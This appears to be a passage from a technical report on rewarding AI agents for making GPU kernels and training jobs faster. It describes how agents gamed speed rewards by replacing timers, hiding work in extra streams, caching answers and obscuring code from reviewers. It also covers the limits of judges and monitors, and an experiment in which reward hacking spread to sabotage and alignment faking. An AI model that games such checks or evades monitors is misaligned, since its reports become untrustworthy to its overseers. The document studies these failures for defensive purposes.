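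In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledges that its own pre-release tests did not reveal misalignment as severe as it later found. It has since added tests for this behavior, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. The company also says that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning is becoming harder.

### What the defenses catch

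The main defenses each leave a gap:

| Defense | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for all GPU work before stopping the clock | Work hidden in other streams | Work moved to before the clock starts |
| Keeping the timer out of the agent's reach | Replaced timing functions | Work that the timer never covered |
| Fresh inputs for every run | Stored answers | Wrong answers within the tolerance |
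| Automatic checks of the program text | Kernels that the program never calls | Kernels that run but do nothing useful |
| A language model as judge | Variations on known tricks | New tricks and disguised code |
| A physical limit on speed | Impossible results | False results that look plausible |

Isolation is the most basic defense. If the agent's code runs in the same program as the timer, it can alter the timer. Lin and colleagues run each submission in its own process and compare the memory addresses of important timing functions before and after the run to detect whether the code has replaced them. They also count the running threads, because agents had hidden work in extra ones.

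A system like ATTUNE, which changes only the settings of a training job, gives the agent fewer ways to tamper. But an agent that can rewrite the training code could also change the step time or token count that the job reports. Timing the job on a separate machine and having the scorer count the tokens itself would be safer.

Stored answers are useless if everything about the input is new, including its memory address. Agents had used memory addresses to recognize inputs, so Lin and colleagues shift the address by 256 bytes and clear the GPU's cache for every timed run. Li and colleagues test correctness on 1,000 random inputs because they found the five used in earlier work insufficient. The equivalent for a training job would be to use texts the agent hasn't seen and check that the weights change in response to them.

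Static checks examine a program without running it. Tehrani and colleagues start at the program's entry point and follow every reference to see whether any leads to a kernel. This catches programs that have no kernel or never call the one they have. It should miss the other four hacks on their list, because a kernel that copies its input or sits in a branch that never runs is still reachable. Running the program under a profiler, as Liu and colleagues do for Dr. Kernel, gives better evidence of which kernels perform the computation.

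For the remaining cases, Tehrani and colleagues use GPT-5 as a judge. Its prompt lists the known hacks and lets it report an unknown one. This helps, but the judge is an earlier version of the model under training, so the two may have the same blind spots. Li and colleagues use a judge only when the reward jumps, and show it the three most similar cases from a database of past hacks. This saves compute but could miss an exploit that raises the score gradually.

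Judges can also overlook hacks in plain view. METR compared two ways of detecting hacks in runs by an earlier Claude model. It found three hacks by inspecting unusually high scores and four by using a language-model monitor, but only two were found by both methods. That made five hacks in total, and both methods may have missed others. Some agents in the NVIDIA work made review harder by storing compiled machine code as text inside their programs, so that neither a person nor a model could read what it did.

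METR also warns against using a judge to penalize hacks during training. This discourages the hacks the judge recognizes but rewards the ones it misses, so the agent may learn to cheat more subtly. METR suggests instead using the monitor to find exploits and then repairing the scoring program. This matters for a speed reward because Tehrani et al. and Li et al. both use a judge whose verdict can affect the reward.

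### How much a speed limit can expose

A physical limit doesn't depend on recognizing the trick. A GPU can't finish a kernel before it has done the necessary arithmetic and moved the necessary data, so the shortest possible time is

T = max(FLOPs ÷ peak FLOPs per second, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

For one problem in their benchmark, Lin and colleagues calculate a minimum runtime of 0.06 milliseconds. Arithmetic sets this limit, because moving the kernel's data, about 126 megabytes, takes only 0.016 milliseconds at the B200's full bandwidth. If a submission appears to run faster, they inspect both the submission and the calculation.

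The calculation has to be checked because a real improvement can also break the limit. The tool uses the sizes of the inputs but not their values, so it can miss mathematical shortcuts. For example, CUDA-L1's 64-fold speedup on the diagonal matrix came from avoiding multiplications by zero, which a simple count of operations would treat as necessary.

The opposite error is more common, because legitimate solutions are usually well below the maximum speed. Suppose PyTorch takes 100 microseconds and the shortest possible time is 50. A solution with the NVIDIA agents' median score would take about 68, so a false reading of 55 would be within the limit and look like excellent work.

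Whole training jobs leave far more room for false results. The Llama-3.1-70B job from the first section had an MFU of 36.4%, so an agent could fake a 2.7-fold speedup without exceeding the hardware's peak. For the GLM-4.5 job, at 7.2%, it could fake almost a 14-fold speedup. ATTUNE really made the MiniMax-M2 job 2.6 times as fast, so large gains aren't suspicious in themselves. A limit based on the job's actual communication and memory traffic would be tighter but harder to calculate correctly.

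### Defenses that came after the exploit

Researchers introduced many of these defenses only after an agent had found the weakness. Li and colleagues corrected their timer after the false 18-fold speedup, and added checks for postponed calculations after the reports on GitHub. Baronio and colleagues banned PyTorch operations after Kevin relied on them. Lin and colleagues designed many of their checks around exploits they had seen, and removed problems whose loose wording let agents avoid the work. GSO added its detector after hacks had been increasing for months.

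Li and colleagues argue that nobody can anticipate such exploits before training. That may be too pessimistic, since exploits that use hidden streams or stored answers are now well known, and later projects can copy the defenses of earlier ones. But agents that tune whole training jobs have access to different software, so their exploits will probably be different.

Finding an exploit during reinforcement learning would mean starting again, which by the earlier estimates would take about a thousand times as many GPU-hours on 64-GPU jobs as on kernels. It would take less compute to let agents with fixed weights search for exploits first, as the NVIDIA team did, and to start reinforcement learning only after fixing the ones they find.

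The defenses also restrict legitimate work. Lin and colleagues ban multiple streams because agents used them to hide work, but engineers also use them to run operations in parallel. They consider the ban acceptable for large language-model kernels, which gain little from multiple streams. The ban would do more harm on a training cluster, where overlapping communication with computation is a standard way to speed up a job.

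### When cheating spreads to other behavior

A hacked speed reward wastes compute and produces an agent that is worse at engineering than its score suggests. It could also make the agent less trustworthy in general, a risk Anthropic studied in an experiment published in November 2025. The researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training, choosing ones they knew were vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, for example by ending the test program early with a signal that everything had passed.

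Once it had learned this, it also behaved worse in situations unrelated to passing tests, though the researchers had not trained it to. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to be aligned with its developers' wishes. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it sabotaged the code in 12% of attempts. Standard safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but the problems persisted when it worked as an agent.

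Three countermeasures worked: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this setting. With inoculation prompting, the model still hacked, but most of the other bad behavior disappeared.

The success of inoculation prompting suggests that the harm comes more from the model learning that it is breaking the rules than from the trick itself. If so, some ways of hacking a speed reward are riskier than others. Replacing a timer is clearly cheating, and o3's answers show that a model can identify it as cheating. The model may treat lower precision or a lazy kernel as an acceptable solution, in which case learning to use them would be less likely to affect its behavior elsewhere.

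The experiment shows that such spreading can happen, but not how likely it is with a speed reward. Its model had learned about the hacks in advance, and its tasks were chosen because they could be hacked. The tests of Kevin, CUDA-L1 and the fine-tuned GPT-5 cover only kernels, so they don't show whether those models changed in other ways.

METR argues that AI development has more robust measures of success than alignment research, such as the running time of kernels. Reward hacking could therefore hold back the automation of safety work more than that of AI development. METR's own results show that kernel timings are also quite vulnerable to reward hacking, but a developer can at least fix the timer, while nobody has a comparable measurement of whether a model is aligned.

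Inoculation prompting would also do little to improve the agent's engineering. An agent that is allowed to tamper with the timer can earn the reward without learning to make training faster, so a speed reward still depends on preventing the hacks.

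## Checking that a faster run trains the same model

An agent can make a job faster without tampering with the timer and still damage the model being trained. Premise 2, that a program can check that a change breaks nothing, therefore requires more than accurate timing. Fan and colleagues ran into two settings at Amazon that speed up a job and change what the model learns without making the job fail.

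### Two settings that change the model

The first is the expert capacity factor. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called the router chooses experts for each token, and some experts receive more tokens than others. The GPU with the busiest expert takes longest, and the others wait for it. A capacity factor prevents this by limiting how many tokens each expert processes. Suppose 8,000 tokens go to eight experts, one expert per token. A capacity factor of 1 limits each expert to 1,000 tokens. If the router sends 1,600 tokens to one expert, 600 of them skip that expert, and the step is faster because the model does less computation.

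The second is a flag named `--grad-reduce-in-bf16`, which halves the traffic between GPUs by sending gradients as 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. It also stops each GPU from adding up the gradients of its own microbatches in 32 bits. The 16-bit format, BF16, has only two to three significant digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and a running total of ones stops there. Real gradients are both positive and negative, so the loss of precision is less extreme, but small contributions disappear in the same way.

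*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured a related effect in a job that kept its weights in BF16. At a low learning rate, 92% of the sampled weights that an update should have changed kept their old value, while the loss looked normal.

Their system, also from Amazon, checks the training of newly released models. It found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning that training continued without an error and the loss kept falling. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed the team's checks for stable training. Software for new models is probably less reliable than average, so these numbers may not apply to established models.

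Some of the problems came from changes that should be harmless. Splitting DeepSeek-V4-Flash's matrices across eight GPUs gave one set of weights eight times its proper gradient, because the software summed a gradient across the GPUs twice. An agent tuning a recipe often changes such splits.

### ATTUNE's correctness gate, step by step

The gate runs outside the agent and compares each candidate recipe with the starting recipe:

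1. Before launch, a script works out the settings the job would actually use, including any that a flag changes indirectly.
2. The script looks up every difference from the baseline in a registry that the agent can't edit.
3. If a change is known to be invalid, the gate refuses to launch the recipe. This class has 182 arguments, including ones that affect the data, batch, optimizer, routing or numerical precision. It also covers combinations that trigger a known defect in the software.
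4. If a change is known to be valid, it passes. Examples are moving layers to other GPUs and packing texts into microbatches differently. A faster kernel for the same function also qualifies if its results are about as close to a 32-bit reference as the default kernel's.
5. Any other change is unknown. The gate lets it through to the next check and lists it in a report for a person to review.
6. After the run, the gate rejects the recipe if its loss at the first training step differs from the baseline's by more than 5%, or if any recorded loss is infinite or not a number.

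The last check works because both recipes start with the same weights and the same texts, so their first losses should differ only by rounding. In Fan and colleagues' tests, legitimate changes moved the first loss by less than 2%. Faults in the forward pass, such as labels shifted by one token, moved it by more than 150%.

The designers wanted the gate never to reject a correct recipe, because that would throw away a real speedup. The tests show what this choice costs:

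| Runs with a known correct verdict | Correct verdicts | What decided |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate runs | 460 of 460 | Both checks passed |
| Faulty settings | 29 of 29 | The registry |
| Faults in the forward pass | 5 of 5 | The first loss |
| Faults in the weight update | 0 of 9 | Neither check |

The 29 of 29 result mostly confirms that the registry rejects what is already on its list. Nineteen of the 29 faults were uneven pipeline splits that agents had proposed for Nemotron-3-Nano before the registry listed them. One such split was the fastest recipe in its campaign. The splits loaded the wrong weights into some layers and at least tripled the first loss, so the loss check would have caught them too.

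It would also have caught a capacity factor of 1, which raised the first loss by 7.6%. But it would have missed the other nine faulty settings, including a tenfold learning rate and the BF16 flag, which moved the first loss by 0.02% and 0.04% respectively. The gate catches these nine only because somebody already knew about the problem. One of them was a real defect, in which splitting GLM-4.5 into 32 pipeline stages halved the term that balances the router's use of experts.

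The gate also uses the starting recipe as its standard of correctness, so if that recipe has a fault, a candidate with the same fault passes.

### Why the first loss misses a skipped gradient reduction

The gate does worst on faults in the weight update. Five of the nine were the same fault, tested on five models. In this fault, the GPUs skip the reduction, the step that combines the gradients of the data-parallel groups, for some of the weights.

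The first loss is computed before the first reduction, so the fault can't affect it, and it was unchanged on all five models. Suppose two groups calculate gradients of 0.6 and 0.2 for the same weight. With the reduction, both use the mean, 0.4. Without it, one copy of the model uses 0.6 and the other uses 0.2, so the copies start to diverge.

Checking the second loss hardly helps, because training usually starts with a very low learning rate and one update barely changes the loss. Eight of the nine faults changed the second loss by at most 0.05%. The ninth, a shift in the set of tokens that count toward the loss, changed it by 2.4%, but a legitimate change had moved it by nearly as much, 2.06%.

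From the third step on, the opposite problem arises, because runs of the same recipe drift apart on their own. On GLM-4.7-Flash, they differed by up to 16.5% at the fourth step. The overall size of the first gradient is no better a test, since legitimate changes shifted it by between −68% and +907%.

Fan and colleagues also tried a standard test from Megatron-Bridge, an NVIDIA training library, which compares whole loss curves. They ran GLM-4.7-Flash's baseline recipe 27 times and compared every run with every other in both directions. Of these 702 comparisons, 151 (22%) failed, even though every run used the same recipe. This model may be an unusually hard case because its loss spikes in the first ten steps. The test passed 132 other legitimate runs, but ATTUNE still treats its result as only advisory.

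A much longer run gives better evidence. The team trained one tuned MiniMax-M2 recipe for 1,000 steps at ten times the usual learning rate. Over the last 100 steps, its loss differed from the original recipe's by an average of 0.89%, about the same as the 0.93% difference between two runs of the tuned recipe. Based on the reported speeds, one such run takes about 245 GPU-hours, more than the 200 used to search for the recipe.

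### Comparing every layer, or proving the split correct

Checks that look inside the training step can find faults much sooner than the loss does. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TTrace*, compare a distributed job with a version of the same program that runs on one GPU:

1. They run the one-GPU version twice, changing its inputs the second time by about one rounding error. The difference between the runs shows how much rounding alone can alter each layer's results.
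2. They run the distributed version for one step with the same weights and data, and reassemble the pieces that different GPUs hold.
3. They compare the layers' outputs, the gradients and the updated weights, and flag any difference well above the expected rounding.

The relative difference between two sets of numbers A and B is ‖A − B‖ ÷ ‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. In the plotted examples, rounding produced relative differences of about the precision of BF16, and bugs produced differences about 100 times as large.

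TTrace detected 11 known bugs and three new ones in NVIDIA's training software. One bug made the model look up the wrong word embeddings. The loss differed by 3% only after 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, so a 1,000-step run might well have missed the bug. TTrace found it in 54 seconds. Two of the 14 bugs were missing communication between GPUs, the kind of fault that ATTUNE's gate can't detect.

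The main limitation is the need for a one-GPU version, because a model like GLM-4.5 is far too large for one GPU. Wen and colleagues therefore test only the first layers, chosen to include every type of layer in the model. They use the model's published code, run in 32-bit precision on a CPU, as the reference. A group of weights fails if its gradient differs from the reference by more than four times the measured noise. This leaves little margin, since correct runs reached 3.44 times the noise and faulty ones started at 4.35. The test also misses faults that appear only in the full model.

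*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) points out that such comparisons give only empirical evidence. A formal proof covers every possible input. Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *TrainVerify*, treat the ordinary one-device program as a function f and the plan that splits it over many GPUs as a function g. They then have a solver prove that

g(x) = f(x) for every input x

The solver works with symbols instead of particular numbers. A direct proof for a large model would be far too big, so TrainVerify cuts the model into stages and checks them separately. It also shrinks the matrices. Lu and colleagues prove that when an operation uses the same formula for every entry, as matrix multiplication does, equality on small matrices implies equality on large ones.

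On a 32-core server, the proof took 12 minutes for Llama3-8B and 8 hours for Llama3-405B distributed across 8,192 GPUs. An earlier preprint by Lu and colleagues reported up to 47 hours for the largest models. The proof rules out missing reductions, wrong scaling and wrong partitions of the work.

However, TrainVerify uses exact arithmetic, without rounding, so it can't detect the harm from adding up gradients in BF16. TTrace would probably miss this too, because it tolerates differences about the size of BF16 rounding. TrainVerify also doesn't check the kernels or the communication software that carry out the plan. It assumes the one-device program is correct, so an agent that could add a capacity factor to that program would get a valid proof about the wrong model.

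| Check | What a pass shows | Time for one check | Skipped gradient reduction | Gradient sums in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATTUNE's gate | No forbidden setting, and a similar first loss | Almost none beyond the speed test | Missed | Refused by name |
| TTrace | One step matches the one-GPU version | 54 seconds in one case | Caught | Probably missed |
| TrainVerify | The split is correct for every input, apart from rounding | 12 minutes to 9 hours | Caught | Missed |
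| 1,000-step run | The loss stays within normal variation | About 245 GPU-hours for MiniMax-M2 | Only if the loss shifts by more than about 1% | Only if the loss shifts by more than about 1% |

Only the check that needs the least compute reliably stops the BF16 flag, and it works because the flag is on a list. Combining that list with a check of the gradients would give the strongest protection.

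### Why MLPerf times training to a quality target

Benchmark designers faced the same problem in comparing training hardware fairly. According to *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), optimizations that raise throughput can lengthen the time to a finished model. Suppose a larger batch raises throughput by 20%, but the model then needs 40% more tokens to reach the same quality. Training takes 1.4 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.17 times as long, despite the higher throughput.

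An earlier benchmark, DAWNBench, timed training up to a quality threshold and, like some speedruns, let contestants use new model architectures and training techniques. MLPerf also times training to a set quality, but it publishes a reference implementation for each task that defines the model and the training procedure. Wen and colleagues note that submissions to MLPerf's closed division must be mathematically equivalent to that reference, which limits how contestants may reach the target. An agent rewarded for reaching a target loss quickly would need a similar rule if its job is to speed up training of a given model rather than design another one.

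*AIBench Training* (2020) reports that running MLPerf's seven benchmarks once took more than 355 hours, even though the researchers stopped one before it reached its target. Five repeats would take over 74 days. Hardware has improved greatly since then, but models have also grown. Repeats are necessary because the time to reach a target varies a lot between runs. Wen and colleagues note that identical training runs in a 2020 study differed in accuracy by up to 2.9 percentage points, even with fixed random seeds.

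Even a modest version of this check would take a lot of compute in reinforcement learning. If each of the 512 rollouts in an update ended with a 1,000-step run at the MiniMax-M2 rate, these runs alone would take about 125,000 GPU-hours, compared with the earlier estimate of 90,000 for all the speed measurements in such an update.

### The gate under a trained policy

Nobody has reported using a gate like ATTUNE's in reinforcement learning, so what follows is inference. The training setup in the section on measurement costs needs 5,120 launches per update, or about 205,000 over 40 updates. Suppose one launch in 1,000 has a fault that speeds up the job and passes the gate. An ATTUNE campaign of 13 launches would have about a 1.3% chance of including such a fault. The reinforcement-learning run would include about 200 even if the rate stayed constant, and the rate would rise because each update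 makes the successful faults more likely.

A speed reward would favor some of the faults that the gate misses. For example, skipping a gradient reduction saves communication time, which often slows large jobs. Fan and colleagues consider faults in the code less important for ATTUNE because its agent can change only settings. That reasoning doesn't apply if the agent is allowed to rewrite the training code, as in Anthropic's test.

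ATTUNE also relies on a person to review unknown changes in a recipe before production. That is reasonable for one recipe per campaign, but 40 updates would produce about 20,000 final recipes. A trained agent would therefore need a gate that rejects unknown changes by default. OpenRecipes, a public leaderboard that Fan and colleagues started, accepts only changes that the registry lists as valid. Such a gate would reject some real speedups that nobody has listed yet. It would still accept a permitted split that triggers an undiscovered bug, like the one that multiplied a gradient by eight.

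A gate for reinforcement learning can be stricter than Amazon's, because accepting a bad recipe teaches the agent to repeat it, which is worse than wasting one rollout by rejecting a good one. The formula from the section on noise suggests that learning would be only about a fifth slower if a test rejected 22% of correct recipes at random and caught every fault.

The more thorough checks also don't have to run on every launch, only on rollouts that beat their group's average. If half of the 512 rollouts in an update do, and each check takes as long as TTrace took on its example, the checks would need about four hours on one server. Larger models would take longer, and someone would have to maintain a trusted reference for every job in the training set. Even so, the checks would add little to the thousands of GPU-hours that the speed measurements use, and they would catch the skipped reductions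 that ATTUNE's gate misses.

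## From a short test to a frontier training run

A reward can accurately measure performance on a small job and still teach an agent little about a much larger one. Premise 5 is that skill shown on small tests carries over to frontier runs. Those runs are larger, which changes how much of the time each part of the work takes, and longer, which makes rare problems more likely to appear.

### Speeding up one part of a step

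A change that speeds up one part of a training step leaves the rest as slow as before. If that part takes a share f of the step and becomes k times as fast, the speed of the whole step rises by a factor of

S = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ k)

By Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a job helps less when that part takes a smaller share of the total time. Suppose an agent doubles the speed of all the arithmetic in a training job. On a small job where arithmetic takes 95% of each step, the step becomes 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.475) = 1.90 times as fast. On a large job where communication and waiting reduce arithmetic's share to 60%, the step becomes only 1 ÷ (0.40 + 0.30) = 1.43 times as fast. An agent tested on the small job would be rewarded for a 90% speedup, but its change would speed up the large job by only 43%.

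The gap can be far wider for a single kernel. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent that uses the company's Gemini models to search for faster programs. The agent found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. This made the kernel 23% faster but cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. The kernel therefore took about 5% of the training time (0.01 ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ 1.23) ≈ 0.05), so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%.

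A 1% saving is worth having on a run that costs tens of millions of dollars, and it shows that a kernel tuned in isolation can help a frontier run. However, Premise 5 requires the agent's skill to carry over, and here only one finished kernel did. The choice of measurement also matters a lot for a reward, because timing the kernel gives a clear signal of 23%, while timing the whole job gives 1%, which is inside ATTUNE's noise band.

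Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, calls the agent a core component of the company's infrastructure but gives no newer figure for Gemini's training time. It reports that the payments company Klarna used the agent to double the training speed of one of its largest models. By Amdahl's law, a change can double a job's speed only if it affects at least half of the running time. Klarna's model also improved, so the agent probably changed what the model learned as well as how fast it trained.

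Tests of whole jobs had similar results. *RSIBench-Infra* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 training and inference tasks on up to 32 accelerators and scored the speed of the complete job, subject to limits on quality. The agents made jobs faster, but they struggled to consistently turn local improvements into gains for the whole job.

### Why the best recipe changes with scale

Amdahl's law assumes the rest of the step adds a fixed amount of time, but in a real job the parts overlap. GPUs can exchange some gradients while still computing others, and this communication adds no time if it finishes before the computation does. Suppose 10 seconds of arithmetic and 6 seconds of communication run at the same time, so the step takes 10 seconds. If an agent halves the arithmetic to 5 seconds, the step takes 6 seconds, because the communication still takes that long. Speeding up the arithmetic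 further would not shorten the step. On a larger cluster, the same exchange might take 12 seconds, and then even the first improvement would not shorten the step.

Adding GPUs can also reverse the ranking of two recipes. The global batch usually stays the same, because changing it would change what the model learns, so each copy of the model gets fewer texts per step. Take a batch of 512 texts and a model that needs eight GPUs per copy. Recipe A splits the model into eight pipeline stages and processes one text per microbatch. Recipe B splits every matrix over the eight GPUs of a server, and communication takes 25% of its time at any scale. By the formula for pipeline idling in the first section, the two recipes run at these shares of full speed:

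| GPUs | Copies of the model | Texts per copy | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 64 | 90% | 75% |
| 512 | 64 | 8 | 53% | 75% |

An agent that practiced on 64 GPUs would learn to prefer recipe A, which is the wrong choice on 512.

A larger cluster can also leave more memory free on each GPU, because many frameworks divide the optimizer's records among the copies of the model. For a model with 70 billion weights and 12 bytes of records per weight, each GPU in this example would hold about 13 gigabytes of records on the small cluster and under 2 on the large one. The difference may be enough to turn off some recomputation. Memory use also depends on the input. Fan and colleagues tuned NVIDIA's recipe for Nemotron-3-Nano on a benchmark with mock tokens and evenly loaded experts. With real text, the tuned recipe ran out of memory until they switched to full recomputation.

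Slow machines also become harder to avoid. If one GPU in 1,000 is unusually slow, a job on 64 GPUs has a 6% chance of including one, while a job on 6,144 almost certainly does. *Agentic Diagnosis for LLM Training at Scale* (Huang and Gu, 2026) describes a job at AMD on 192 GPUs whose throughput fell by 20% after 97 steps, recovered, and then fell by 23%. Four of its 24 servers had network trouble, and the other 20 had to wait for them. Replacing the four servers raised throughput by 30%.

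Such waiting also makes other improvements less valuable. If arithmetic took 95% of the healthy step, it would take only 73% of the slowed one. Doubling the speed of arithmetic would then make the job 1.57 times as fast, compared with 1.90 times without the waiting.

### A bottleneck that moved

ATTUNE's best campaign on GLM-4.5 shows how much the value of a change depends on the rest of the recipe. The job ran on 128 GPUs, and the starting recipe processed 728 tokens per second per GPU. The agent made these launches in order:

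| Launch | Change | Tokens per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep expert traffic within a server, and use 16 pipeline stages instead of 8 | 708 |
| 2 | Turn off tensor parallelism, with 8 stages | Out of memory |
| 3 | Turn off tensor parallelism, with 16 stages | Out of memory |
| 4 | Add full recomputation to launch 3 | 1,073 |
| 5 | Go back to 8 stages and expert traffic between servers | About 668 |
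| 6 | Divide the layers differently among the stages | About 1,083 |
| 7 | Use DeepEP, another library for sending tokens to experts | About 1,022 |
| 8 | Give each GPU two smaller pipeline stages | 1,090 |
| 9 | Add context parallelism | About 602 |

The approximate values are the agent's estimates for runs it stopped early. Launch 8 became the final recipe, and in the final measurement it was 54.7% faster than the original.

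After launch 1, the agent concluded that the experts' location made no difference. Launch 4 then removed much of the other communication and added arithmetic that took little extra time because the GPUs had been idle between kernels. When the agent moved the expert traffic back between servers in launch 5, the job ran about 38% slower. According to the agent, other delays had hidden this traffic in the slow recipe but no longer did in the fast one.

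That explanation is plausible, but launches 1 and 5 also changed the number of pipeline stages, so they don't isolate the effect of expert placement. Another campaign on the same job suggests that placement could matter even on a slower recipe. It kept tensor parallelism and the eight stages, but moved the expert traffic inside a server, switched to DeepEP and turned off some overlapping of communication. Together, these changes gained 24.7%. DeepEP can't run between servers on Amazon's network, so that gain required moving the experts. In launch 7, however, DeepEP made the job about 5% slower.

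Rewarding each launch separately would have discouraged the two changes in launch 1, although the winning recipe kept both. Rewarding only the final recipe avoids this, but the agent could still learn from one job that DeepEP is good and from another that it is bad. It needs to learn which conditions determine whether DeepEP helps, and that probably takes practice on jobs of many sizes.

### What carries over from past runs

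ATTUNE's written notes give some idea of how well an agent generalizes from such results. About a fifth of them were wrong, including the one about turning off tensor parallelism, which made the winning recipe possible. That note misled the agent in another GLM-4.5 campaign.

The agent had written its lessons as general rules, without the measurements behind them. Fan and colleagues now store each new lesson with the runs that support it and the job it came from. Reinforcement learning produces no such record, so a developer could discover a wrong generalization only by testing the trained agent on new jobs.

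Evidence on longer runs is more encouraging. The 1,000-step run that checked the loss of a tuned MiniMax-M2 recipe also measured its speed. Over steps 10 to 999, the recipe was 2.66 times as fast as the original, which is within about 2% of the 2.71 times measured over ten steps in the short benchmark.

But this run used the same 64 GPUs as the benchmark and took less than four hours, so it doesn't show whether the result would hold on larger clusters or over weeks of training. Fan and colleagues say that a recipe's gain may not transfer to another setting.

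### Measuring one server and calculating the rest

If the best recipe depends on scale, an agent needs rewards for large jobs, which take a lot of compute to measure. AMD's Primus Projection, the system in *Beyond the Trial-and-Error Loop*, offers a compromise. It measures kernels on a few GPUs, by default one server with eight, and calculates the speed of the full cluster in three steps:

1. **Shrink the job.** The system removes pipeline parallelism first, then reduces expert parallelism, and finally tensor parallelism if necessary. For example, a job with four pipeline stages and experts spread over eight GPUs needs 32 GPUs. Removing the pipeline leaves eight GPUs, and removing expert parallelism leaves one. The system also cuts the number of experts so that each GPU has as many as in the full job.
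2. **Measure each type of layer.** Layers of the same type take the same time, so the system times the forward and backward pass of one layer per type.
3. **Restore the full size.** It simulates the pipeline schedule with the measured times, then adds the estimated cost of communication that the small test left out.

The order in the first step reflects how accurately each part can be restored. A pipeline follows fixed rules, so a program can simulate its schedule exactly. Removing tensor parallelism changes the shape of the matrices, which makes its effect harder to calculate. The resulting estimate is

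step time = pipeline time + communication that doesn't overlap with arithmetic + optimizer time

The paper compares these estimates with real runs on AMD's GPUs. A positive error means that the estimate was too fast.

| Job | GPUs in the real run | Error when measuring on 1 GPU | Error when measuring on 8 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8-bit | 64 | +8.9% | +8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 8-bit | 64 | +8.2% | +5.7% |
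| Llama-3.1-70B, 16-bit | 64 | −7.4% | −7.5% |
| Mixtral-8x22B, 16-bit | 32 | +6.1% | +1.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, 8-bit | 256 | Not given | −1.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit | 1,024 | Not given | −4.7% |

These errors are small for such a large extrapolation, but they aren't all in the same direction. In the real runs, the 8-bit Llama-3.1-70B recipe was 47% faster than the 16-bit one. The estimated difference was 68%, so an agent rewarded based on these estimates would overrate the switch to 8 bits.

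Rankings were more reliable among recipes that used the same precision. On sets of seven to nine recipes for three models, the system always identified the fastest one, and for two of the models it got the whole order right. However, the system doesn't model jobs competing for the network, and it forces an even load on the experts during measurement. When some experts were deliberately overloaded, the error reached 53–71%, and a correction brought it below 10%.

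AMD's tuning agent uses these estimates to score recipes as it searches. On Mixtral-8x22B, it found a recipe that ran at 4,402 tokens per second per GPU on four servers, 27% more than AMD's published figure of 3,475. However, the agent's recipe uses 8-bit numbers, while the published one uses 16-bit. That could explain the whole difference, judging by the 47% gap between 8-bit and 16-bit runs on Llama-3.1-70B, though those runs also differed in batch size. The paper says that 8-bit recipes need a separate check of how well the model learns.

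The method could greatly reduce the GPU time needed to compute rewards for large jobs. A measurement took about 25 GPU-minutes, so the 5,120 measurements in the earlier example of a policy update would need about 2,100 GPU-hours, compared with 90,000 for real launches on 64 GPUs. However, the agent would be practicing on a partly simulated cluster and could exploit the simulator's errors, as described earlier. A developer would still need some full-size launches to find those errors.

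*ForgeTrain* (2026) takes the opposite approach. Its agents write a whole training framework from an empty repository, and each milestone must pass a real training run that checks both speed and training quality. This avoids projection errors, but the results may not hold for training runs that differ from the one used in the check.

### How large the published tests are

ATTUNE's largest evaluation used 128 GPUs, while AMD's agent chose the recipe for the 1,024-GPU run of DeepSeek-V3. That run reached 2,946 tokens per second per GPU. Most of the agent's improvement came from a larger global batch, which raised the estimated speed from 1,869 to 2,808. AMD measured only the final recipe, so the size of the gain is an estimate. ATTUNE would have rejected the larger batch because it changes the training itself.

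Google's PROMPTS agent covered jobs on up to 2,048 chips, but it only matched splits that experts had already found. AlphaEvolve's kernel probably ran on more chips than any of these, since it was used to train Gemini, but Google DeepMind doesn't say how many.

Frontier runs are much larger. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs in 2024, and the noise measurements discussed earlier included a run on more than 64,000, over 60 times as many as in AMD's largest test. Most of the published evidence therefore comes from jobs where some effects of scale are still weak.

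AI developers may have better evidence that they haven't published. Anthropic's 52-fold speedup comes from a small program on CPUs, so it can't show whether such gains carry over to frontier training runs. In a different kind of work described in the same report, a result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Agents running their own research project on how a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one had closed 97% of a performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers.

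### Problems that a few steps don't reveal

Much of the work of running a frontier job is dealing with failures. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and attributes about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Reflection AI's Beam run, on fewer than half as many GPUs, had to recover about once every five hours. Beam had about 1.6 times as many recoveries per GPU-hour as Llama 3 had interruptions, though its recoveries may include planned restarts.

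Short tests almost never include such events. Beam had one recovery for every 31,000 GPU-hours, while a MiniMax-M2 launch in ATTUNE uses 17.6 GPU-hours. At that rate, about one launch in 1,800 would have a failure. Those failures would also mislead the agent, because a good recipe that happened to run on a broken GPU would score zero.

Huang and Gu's cases show how other problems escape a short test:

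- One job crashed at step 71 because the software declared two healthy processes dead. It did so after 15 minutes without a signal from them. At that job's speed of 30 seconds per step, a 14-step test would have finished in seven minutes.
- Jobs that resumed from a checkpoint ran 1% slower than fresh ones, because the restore left about 17 extra threads running on each server. A test that starts fresh can't show this, and a 1% loss is too small for one launch to detect anyway.
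- Another job began to slow down around step 450, when the router changed how it distributed tokens among the experts. The hardware was fine.

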